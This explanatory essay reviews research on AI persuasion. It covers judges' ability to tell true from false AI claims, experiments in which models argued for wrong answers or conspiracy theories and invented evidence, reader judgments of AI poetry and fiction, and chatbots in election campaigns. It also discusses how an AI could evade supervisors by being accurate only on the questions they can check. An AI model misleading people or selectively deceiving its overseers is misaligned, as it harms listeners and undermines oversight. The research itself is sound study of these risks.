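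In an invented example, a judge hears equal numbers of true and false claims and accepts 84% of the true ones and 31% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.49. When a more persuasive AI makes the claims, the judge accepts 93% of the true ones and 69% of the false ones. Overall agreement rises from 57.5% to 81%, but d′ falls to about 0.98, and the share of correct verdicts falls from 76.5% to 62%. Someone who measured only how often the judge agreed would think the AI had improved.

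Only part of the extra agreement in this example comes from worse discrimination. If the judge had only become more trusting, with d′ still at 1.49, and accepted 93% of true claims, they would have accepted about 49% of false ones. They accepted 20 percentage points more false claims than that because they had also become worse at telling true from false. The same question arises in experiments on real listeners, since a persuasive AI might make them more trusting, less discriminating or both.

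### A quiz with deliberately bad advice

Liu and colleagues tested this in the quiz where Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than paid humans. Each of 888 people answered ten two-choice questions, a mix of trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with Claude or another person. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice. They also knew that their partner might be an AI and that its advice might be unhelpful.

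| Quiz takers | Accuracy with arguments for the right answer | Accuracy with arguments for the wrong answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% (no persuader) | 70.2% (no persuader) | 1.06 |
| With a paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.09 |
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.06 |

Claude raised listeners' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. Listeners still rejected Claude's wrong answers slightly more often than they accepted them.

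The d′ values follow from the accuracy figures if choosing the persuader's answer counts as accepting it. For people working alone, the calculation uses how often they chose the right answer (70.2%) and the wrong one (29.8%). By this measure, Claude made people more willing to agree but no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also reports how often people went along with each persuader. These rates don't quite match its accuracy figures, and they give a d′ of 1.31 for Claude and 1.42 for human persuaders. The gap between Claude and the humans is small in both calculations, and group averages aren't enough to tell whether it is due to chance.

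A person who agrees more readily but discriminates no better depends more on how often the adviser is right. If Claude argued for the right answer in a share q of cases, accuracy would be

82.4q + 55.1(1 − q)

People's accuracy with an adviser would exceed the 70.2% they managed alone if the adviser were right in more than about 55% of cases. An adviser like Claude would therefore help even if it were wrong in four cases out of ten.

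In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People scored 75.3% alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. This time, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did fall, from a d′ of about 1.37 alone to 1.17 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek would have had to be right more than about 68% of the time to improve their accuracy.

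Both break-even points assume that people would react to each piece of advice the same way if the share of good advice changed. That is doubtful, because the quiz takers adjusted during the quiz. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point per question. Acceptance of its wrong answers fell by 1.6 points per question. Acceptance of its right answers fell less, and that decline could have been due to chance.

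Some quiz takers seem to have noticed that Claude was wrong. Those who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. Agreement with human persuaders did not show a similar drop. Liu and colleagues did not preregister this analysis, but it suggests that real supervisors could protect themselves by including questions they can already answer and checking what the AI tells them. This defence would fail if an AI were accurate on the questions that supervisors can check and inaccurate on the rest.

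### More persuasive models made more false claims

Liu and colleagues told their models which wrong answers to defend. A model told only to persuade may also mislead people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The models made 466,769 fact-checkable claims, and another model with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84, out of a maximum of 1, with those of professional fact-checkers.

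Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But the instruction to focus on facts and evidence made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims scored above 50 for accuracy under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

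The number of claims matters as much as the percentage that are accurate. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. At 25 and 10 claims, a listener would hear about 16 accurate claims instead of 8, and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2. Listeners may have learned more true things from the fact-heavy conversations, but they also had many more claims to judge.

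Training had comparable effects. The researchers built a *reward model*, a second AI system that predicts which reply will shift a listener's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The researchers also tried training the chatbot to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
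|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 pp | −12.5 points |
| Llama models with replies chosen by the reward model | +2.3 pp | −2.2 points |
| Llama models trained on successful conversations | +0.3 pp (could be chance) | +4.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B told to use made-up information | −0.7 pp (could be chance) | −2.5 points |

The two changes that clearly increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. But false claims don't seem to be persuasive in themselves. When Llama was told to make things up (last row), it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. Across all the experiments, the researchers also found no sign that false claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. They think the false claims were probably a by-product. Perhaps models run short of solid facts when they have to produce so many claims.

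The models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 across all models and instructions. Still, if listeners could spot false claims and held them against the speaker, we would expect the less accurate conversations to lose some of their persuasive effect.

### What listeners noticed

In their contest between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (correlation 0.05). That share accounted for only about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion.

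People also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, as much as from true ones, and the two were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. If listeners had discounted the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

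Accuracy varied widely, with some models more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less, so the correlation is unlikely to be low just because everyone received about the same share of falsehoods. A better objection is that the question used the word "lied", which implies intent. A participant might have thought that a partner was mistaken without accusing them of lying.

Nobody asked the participants to look for errors or paid them to find any. The results show what people notice during a conversation about politics, which is how most people encounter such claims. Someone whose job is to audit an AI system would look harder, but these experiments didn't measure how much better that person would do.

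A model can evidently persuade people in a measured tone, so listeners can't count on overconfidence to reveal a misleading AI. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than human persuaders, and that this partly accounted for its success. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that their newer models used fewer such words than the humans did, and that adjusting for this difference didn't reduce AI's lead.

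### One AI for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether listeners are harder to persuade of a falsehood than of the truth. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false.

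The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. This version raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against one. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which promoted the theories just as readily. It raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. In both experiments, the difference between the size of the increase and the size of the decrease was no larger than chance could explain.

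When the ordinary model argued for the theories, 22.8% of its claims were false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against them. This fivefold difference could have alerted participants, but on average it did not protect them.

In both experiments, people who heard arguments for the theory gave higher ratings for strength and informativeness than people who heard arguments against it. This may be because they had chosen a theory they found half plausible, so the AI arguing for it was agreeing with them and the AI arguing against it was contradicting them. But a pooled analysis of all four experiments suggests the opposite pattern in the ratings, so this difference is less certain than the changes in belief.

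The fourth experiment used newer models and gave them explicit permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall in belief when told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Grok was about as persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy theories as when arguing against them, even though four-fifths of its claims for them were false. Gemini was more persuasive when arguing against the theories, while Claude was more persuasive when arguing for them. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

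The truth did have an advantage in producing large changes of belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their conspiracy theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Listeners sometimes drop a belief altogether after hearing a good refutation, whereas arguments for a conspiracy theory more often persuade them that it might be true.

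Arguments against the theory also had more effect than arguments for it on what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing arguments against the theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory raised public support by 8 or 9 points at most. People may demand more evidence when their reputation is at stake. If so, a judge who has to defend a verdict in front of others might be harder to fool, although nobody in this experiment actually posted anything.

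### Talking people out of false beliefs

In the best-known hopeful study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and would resist facts.

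*Science*, which published the paper, has since issued an expression of concern, a notice that a paper may have problems. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had learned of inconsistencies in their reporting and problems in the public dataset. They then told the journal that the screening criteria in the manuscript didn't match those in the published analysis. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Nyhan said that journals should fully replicate results from the researchers' data and code before publication. The study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has included a set of correction data since 29 September 2026, and its summary now lists 2,044 believers in the main analyses.

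Other experiments make it unlikely that the effect was an artefact of the screening. The 2026 experiments with GPT-4o reduced belief by about a fifth among people who were unsure of their theory, though Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked on them. *Just the facts* varied the conversations with GPT-4 in eight ways among 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. The effect also doesn't seem to depend on special trust in machines. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the conversations reduced belief even when people thought they were talking to a human.

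These results show that people respond to evidence, even against something they believe, but not that they can tell good evidence from bad, because the AI in these studies always argued against the theories. Someone who believed whatever a well-informed partner said would have improved just as much. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told a similar AI to argue for the theories, belief rose about as much as it had fallen when the AI argued against them.

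### Labels, warnings and fact-checks

Telling people that an AI wrote a message may not help them judge its claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues in which such labels didn't make the messages less persuasive. Even a label that made them less persuasive wouldn't show which claims were false, so people would probably accept fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones, with no gain in d′, their ability to tell the two apart.

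General warnings have the same weakness. Quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' experiments knew the advice might be unhelpful, but they still accepted almost half of Claude's wrong answers. They seem to have learned more from their own experience with the AI than from the warning.

Long experience of AI may also help. Across the conspiracy experiments, frequent users of AI were harder to sway, while people who said they trusted AI were easier. But the estimate combines movement towards and away from the theories, so frequent users may have been better at spotting falsehoods or just less willing to change their minds. Education made only a small difference, and political views and age made no clear difference.

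A listener could also check the AI's claims, but a typical conversation with a full-speed AI contains about 37 of them. At two minutes each, checking them all would take about an hour and a quarter. Few people would do that after a conversation about pensions, and a supervisor who reviews hundreds of AI answers a day wouldn't have time.

Even perfect fact-checking would not fully protect listeners. In their third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, which should work somewhat like a fact-checker that removes false claims before the listener reads them. False claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of what the model said in favour of conspiracy theories. Its arguments for the theories still raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before.

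Part of that improvement came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. Often it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. It could still select suggestive facts, leave out context and arrange true statements to imply something false. In the first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a theory also raised belief by about 11 points. A judge who confirms every sentence can therefore still accept a false conclusion, and would also need to know what the AI left out.

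Corrections afterwards were more effective. In the first experiment, some participants heard an AI argue for a theory. The researchers then told them that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard arguments against a theory kept their lower belief after a correction, so the second conversation did not simply reverse the first one's effect. But the researchers arranged all of these corrections immediately, and they knew exactly what the AI had been told to do. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to notice that the listener needed a correction.

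## Can readers still judge AI poetry and fiction?

Most readers can't reliably tell AI poems and short stories from human ones, and in blind tests they often prefer the AI's. These results don't settle whether AI writes better, because literary quality is a matter of taste and can't be checked against facts the way a popular conspiracy theory can.

Studies of AI writing often merge the questions of who wrote a text, which text readers prefer, and which text is better. Authorship has a right answer, so researchers can check readers' guesses. Preference is a fact about readers, so researchers can learn it by asking them. Judging quality requires a standard, and AI writing may be better by one standard and worse by another.

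### ChatGPT against ten famous poets

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, which newspapers covered widely. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) describes how they chose the poems. They took five fairly short poems by each of ten poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, Eliot, Ginsberg, Plath and Dorothea Lasky. Then they asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, regardless of quality.

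In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one named poet and five imitations. They did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. According to the publisher's press release at Nature Asia (2024), the five poems participants least often judged to be human-written were all by real poets.

In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. A group of 230 were not told who had written the poems and guessed after each one whether it was by a human or an AI. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed this group's answers in *Beauty Is Human*. The readers guessed right 47.3% of the time. They judged 61% of the AI poems to be human work but only 55% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.15. They also rated the AI poems higher, at an average of 5.30 out of 7 against 4.18 for the human poems.

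A negative d′ suggests that readers noticed a real difference between the two kinds of poem but misinterpreted it. Porter and Machery think the difference was that the AI poems were simpler. The AI poems expressed a mood or theme plainly, while the human poems needed study, and readers more often complained that a human poem "doesn't make sense". Because readers expected to prefer human poetry, they took their enjoyment of an easy poem as a sign that a human had written it.

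The reanalysis fits this explanation. For each extra point readers gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a human wrote it, whether or not one had. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in an online test with 50 pictures, where people were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. But people could also enjoy a work more because they already suspect that a human made it.

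Davis, a computer scientist, objects that the AI and human poems are easy to tell apart. Nearly all of ChatGPT's were in regular metre, and 42 were in four-line stanzas, usually with a simple rhyme scheme. He gives a rule, based only on stanza form and rhyme, that correctly sorts about 88% of each group. He expects readers would score very high if they first saw five examples of each kind. If he is right, the experiment's results reflect readers' unfamiliarity with ChatGPT's habits more than its skill.

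The preference result has problems too. Davis points out that most of these poets did not write for mass appeal, and that Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better. In the second experiment, the human poems were by five of the poets and the AI poems imitated the other five, so nobody compared Eliot with an imitation of Eliot. One of the 50 ChatGPT poems was also the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* rather than a new poem.

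### Later blind tests

Readers who know poetry have not done clearly better. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people with knowledge of English poetry and AI writing correctly identified 45% of AI poems and 42.5% of human ones. The paper also reports that no one detected 30 of the AI poems. However, the panel made only 320 judgements of 180 poems, so a poem could go undetected if only one or two people misjudged it.

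Short fiction gives similar results. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes two experiments in which 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme. They picked out the human author about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other.

Some of the most widely shared tests have weak designs. In 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence and three other professional authors each wrote a very short story, and ChatGPT 5 wrote four on the same subject. Lawrence (2025) reports that readers gave the AI stories higher average scores and put one of them first. One of the human authors took the test, guessed authorship wrong four times out of five and chose two AI stories as the best. Lawrence says the test wasn't rigorous, and *AIs can beat human fiction writers* objects that novelists may not be good at flash fiction.

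The New York Times ran a much larger quiz in 2026. More than 86,000 readers compared pairs of passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. But an AI had chosen the human passages, and the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) says some of them weren't especially good. FlowingData (2026) adds that short, isolated passages don't require a writer to stay coherent, which humans probably still do better.

### Trained writers as judges

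Expert readers at first gave a very different verdict from the public, then changed it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing MFA programmes. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words, each imitating the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. They were paid $75 per passage and had no deadline. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts and a description of what should happen in the passage.

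The researchers then *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each. They cut each book into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained each model to turn the descriptions back into its author's prose. The researchers left the test passages out of the training and checked that the models weren't copying sentences from the books.

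The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often they all chose the AI passage.

| Readers | Prompted AI: closer to the author's style | Prompted AI: better written | Fine-tuned AI: closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned AI: better written |
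|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The paper's headline numbers sound more dramatic, because they are odds ratios comparing the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. When readers must pick one of two, these odds are inverses of each other. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI, then

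odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

A share of 74% means odds of about 2.85 to 1. Squaring that gives 8.1, close to the odds ratio of 8.16 that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. They report percentages for the fine-tuned models, and those for the prompted models can be calculated from the odds ratios.

The experts may have changed their minds because fine-tuning improved the AI's writing or because it made the AI harder to recognise. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and before fine-tuning, the more detectable a passage was, the less the experts liked it. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. Because clichés both weaken writing and make it easier to recognise as AI, these data can't fully separate the two explanations.

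The experts' agreement suggests that they weren't just looking for signs of AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On writing quality, the experts' kappa rose from 0.41 with the prompted AI to 0.67 with the fine-tuned AI. If fine-tuning had only removed the signs of AI, the experts should have agreed less. General readers barely agreed, with kappas of 0.08 and 0.12.

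The fine-tuned models beat trained writers at imitating well-known authors. This shows that expert readers' preference for human work, which was strong when the AI had only a prompt, can disappear after some cheap extra training. It doesn't show that AI writes better than the best humans, because nobody asked readers to choose between the models' work and the authors' own. Imitating someone else's voice for 450 words is also an unusual task for a novelist, and the models were trained on every book by the author they imitated, while the writers received 20 excerpts.

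### Literary prizes

Prize juries are experts too, and some may already have rewarded AI writing without knowing it. The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026) says readers and a five-judge panel chose five regional winners from 7,806 entries for the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. One was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir. A judge called his language "sublime", but other readers thought they recognised patterns typical of ChatGPT. According to ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026), the detector Pangram classified the whole story as AI-written. Pangram also flagged two other regional winners from 2026, but none of the winning stories from 2012 to 2024.

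Nazir denied using AI, as The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said it was satisfied that he hadn't, and Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that he went on to win overall. So the case isn't evidence that AI can win a major prize. Either skilled judges failed to recognise AI writing, or many other readers and a detector mistook human writing for AI writing. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, Pangram misclassified none of the human passages but missed nearly all of the fine-tuned AI ones, so a careful cheat could probably get past it.

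Competitions that allow AI provide firmer evidence because entrants say how they used it. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists several. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award received 2,107 entries for its 2026 round, and the organisers counted 491 as partly AI-created. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. This doesn't clearly show that AI gave them an advantage, since the grand-prize winner apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. Another winner started with material from ChatGPT, corrected its logic and rewrote it extensively.

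The most striking case on Yu's list dates from 2021, when a Slovak national prize for the best original poetry book went to a collection by "Liza Gennart", a version of the early language model GPT-2 that two people had trained on 2,108 Slovak works. They selected the poems and edited them lightly. Picking the best of many AI poems adds human judgement, which Porter and Machery deliberately excluded by keeping the first poems ChatGPT generated.

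### What would count as better?

The simplest standard is majority preference. If an AI wrote better poems than any human, most readers would presumably choose them over the best human poems in blind comparisons. But ChatGPT-3.5 has already come close to passing that test with poems Davis calls staggeringly banal. A great AI poet whose work was as difficult as Eliot's could also fail it. An AI trained to please the majority could pass by writing easy poems, with regular rhymes, familiar feelings and no line that needs a second reading.

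Readers who see one text at a time also can't notice that it resembles many others, so a model could please every reader with a single story even if its stories keep repeating a few themes. *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a blog post, quotes the view that the stories show a high level of skill but gradually drift towards the same obsessions.

Even so, majority preference is a reasonable standard for thrillers and birthday verses, which are written to please. Davis has no doubt that the real Whitman is better than the imitation, but accepts that preferring "the cheery, shallow AI poem may be perfectly reasonable".

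Agreement among trained readers is a harder test. If AI wrote better than anyone, experts working separately would keep choosing its work over the best human work, including whole novels, and would mostly agree on which of its texts were good. The fine-tuned models have met a small part of this standard. They were trained to reconstruct the authors' own passages and not on readers' verdicts, so their win is better evidence of skill than the same win by a system trained on such verdicts.

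Experts do not always agree, though. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five Korean-literature majors ranked poems by how naturally they read as human work, and their agreement was only 0.378 on a scale much like kappa's. When experts do agree, they may only be following the same fashion. A developer who trained a model on the verdicts of one group of MFA writers would probably get a model that writes in the style those programmes reward. Experts from other traditions, whose opinions were not used in the training, would be harder to fool.

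Critics have often relied on a third standard, survival over time. If today's AI writing were better than any human's, people a century from now would still reread, quote and teach it, while most of today's human books would be out of print. Passing fashions and gimmicks matter less over a century. It is also hard to train a system to please future readers, because their judgments aren't available yet.

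But a poem's survival partly reflects fame. For *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without the authors' names. According to George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, they praised bombast by Alfred Noyes and responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell suspected that most of them would have "fallen on their faces" if they had seen Donne's name. The students may have been poor readers, or Donne's survival may have depended on teachers telling people to admire him.

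Survival can be gamed as well. Chakrabarty and colleagues report a typical cost of $81 for fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words, before any editing. Someone could publish thousands of such books and wait for a few to last by luck. An AI system that recommended books or drew up reading lists could also favour the kind of writing it produces. The verdict would also come decades too late for anyone who has to judge a system now. Researchers could try a shorter version by asking readers to reread the same poems after a month and say which ones they still like.

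### Does it matter who the author is?

Readers judge the same words more harshly when they think an AI wrote them. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, people who were told the poems were by an AI rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than people who were told they were by humans, regardless of who wrote them. Chen and colleagues put the difference in overall quality at 0.81 points on the seven-point scale. The poets' fame may explain some of that difference, because the "human" label also named a well-known poet. For comparison, readers who were not told who wrote the poems rated the AI ones 1.12 points above the human ones.

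*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports the same bias towards supposedly human work in a test with passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them. The bias appeared among both 556 people and 13 AI models, so using AI judges wouldn't remove it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments outside literature, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who had already suspected it.

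People who consider blind preference the only fair test have a strong argument. If a label changes the rating of identical words, any labelled comparison partly measures prejudice. People's stated opinions are also a poor guide to what they like. In the picture test, 47% of the people who most disliked AI art chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80% of that group believed a human had made it.

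The opposing view is that hiding the author removes part of the work. In *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, Dancey-Downs opposes a French prize for machine-made novels. One argument for this view is that a poem about a father's death is partly testimony. A reader who learns that nobody's father died has good reason to see the same words differently, as with a forged memoir. The *human-authorship halo* paper cites research in which readers understood satire better when they knew the author's intention. If literary value depends on a human life behind the words, it makes no sense to ask whether AI has surpassed Sylvia Plath, because AI has no such life.

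Readers admire *Beowulf* without knowing who composed it, and defenders of blind tests can cite this in reply. But those readers assume that a person composed it, and much of their interest is in that person's world.

The objection is stronger for some qualities than for others. Learning that an AI wrote a poem can reasonably change what a reader thinks of its sincerity, but it shouldn't change how the poem sounds. In Porter and Machery's experiment, readers rated poems on 14 qualities, including rhythm and sound. The AI label lowered ratings on 13 of the 14, so it must have lowered them for rhythm, sound or both. Some of the penalty for AI authorship is therefore prejudice. Researchers could estimate how much by having people rate a poem blind, then telling them who wrote it and asking which ratings they wanted to change and why.

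## Does persuasive skill give AI political influence?

Persuasive skill has so far given AI less political influence than experiments suggest. Chatbots can change how people say they will vote, but only if those people talk to them, and few voters talk to a campaign's chatbot unless a researcher pays them to. However, a small effect on a real election would be very hard to detect, so the lack of visible influence is weaker evidence against a real effect than it seems.

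### Chatbots in three election campaigns

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on voters during three national campaigns. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a 100-point scale, then exchanged a few rounds of messages with an AI model that argued for one of them, chosen at random. The sample sizes and most of the effects below come from *The Doctor Will See You Now*, a health news site, and the vote-switching results come from an AFP report in *Vanguard*, a Nigerian newspaper.

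| Election | Participants | Shift towards the chatbot's candidate among opponents | Said they would switch their vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 3.9 points (Trump voters towards Harris); 1.5 points (Harris voters towards Trump) | About 1 in 25 |
| Canadian parliament, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |

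The shift towards Harris was about four times as large as the effect of video ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Americans probably moved less than Canadians and Poles because they knew so much about Trump and had firm opinions of him. About a third of the American effect remained after a month, which would be a little over one point for Trump voters. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told AFP that any effect lasting a month is rare in social science, but he added that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

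Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones. Rand thinks the models were reproducing a pattern in their training data, because studies have found more inaccuracy in right-leaning content online. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) worry that such imbalances could spread falsehoods unevenly even when a campaign tells its chatbot to be truthful. The pro-Trump chatbot also had the smaller effect, but it talked to different voters, so we can't tell whether its inaccuracy was the reason.

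Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it isn't clear that the effects would carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). The warning may have put them on guard, which would make the results more impressive. But they had also agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas a campaign has to get people to listen in the first place.

### Getting voters to listen

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, a step that experiments skip by paying participants. According to Simon, conversations with a chatbot in the largest British experiment changed opinions 41% to 52% more than single written messages did. But a chatbot has more trouble getting attention than an advertisement does, because a campaign can show a written message to people who never asked for it, while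 a conversation needs the voter to write back.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured both steps, starting with how well chatbots persuade people who have to listen. In one experiment with 5,198 Americans, some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Whether the chatbot called itself an AI or a human made no detectable difference.

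A second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot did no better than the ads, and on one of the two measures it did slightly worse. This seems inconsistent with the fourfold advantage over ads in the American election experiment. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues took their ad figure from earlier elections, whereas Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot or an ad within the same study. Lin and colleagues also asked about candidates, while Chen and colleagues asked about policies.

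Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of persuading one voter, assuming that 5 in every 100 people are still persuaded a month after a conversation. On Prolific, a conversation cost about $2.39, or $48 per persuaded voter. Recruiting people to chat through ads on Meta's platforms raised the cost per persuaded voter to $74, or $53 when the ads also offered participants $1. For unskippable YouTube ads, they estimated $100.

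The chatbot looks cheaper only because the researchers assumed that much more of its effect would survive outside a survey. Twelve experts estimated this share for the video ads, and their median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaign contact often has very little effect. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect, while acknowledging that this might be too generous. With the median of 14%, the same calculation gives about $7 per persuaded voter for the YouTube ads, far below any of the chatbot's costs.

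### Where the figure of 73 comes from

A statistic often cited in discussions of AI persuasion comes from the same research. In September 2026, the Chinese business site Huxiu summarised it as showing that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

An ad offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot was seen by 8,253 Meta users. Of these, 102 (about 1.2%) sent the chatbot at least one message, and 73 (about 0.9%) sent at least two. Nobody asked the other 8,000 or so whether they would talk to an AI about politics. They saw an ad while doing something else and didn't respond to it, which is how people usually treat ads.

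The figure is therefore a poor measure of attitudes to AI, but it still gives some indication of reach. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages and 57,000 extra votes. They suspect even this is too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to other advertisers. By comparison, they estimate that a month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes. These estimates suggest that chatbots could have some use as a campaign tool, but they again assume that chatbots keep their full effect outside a survey and that ads keep only 1% of theirs.

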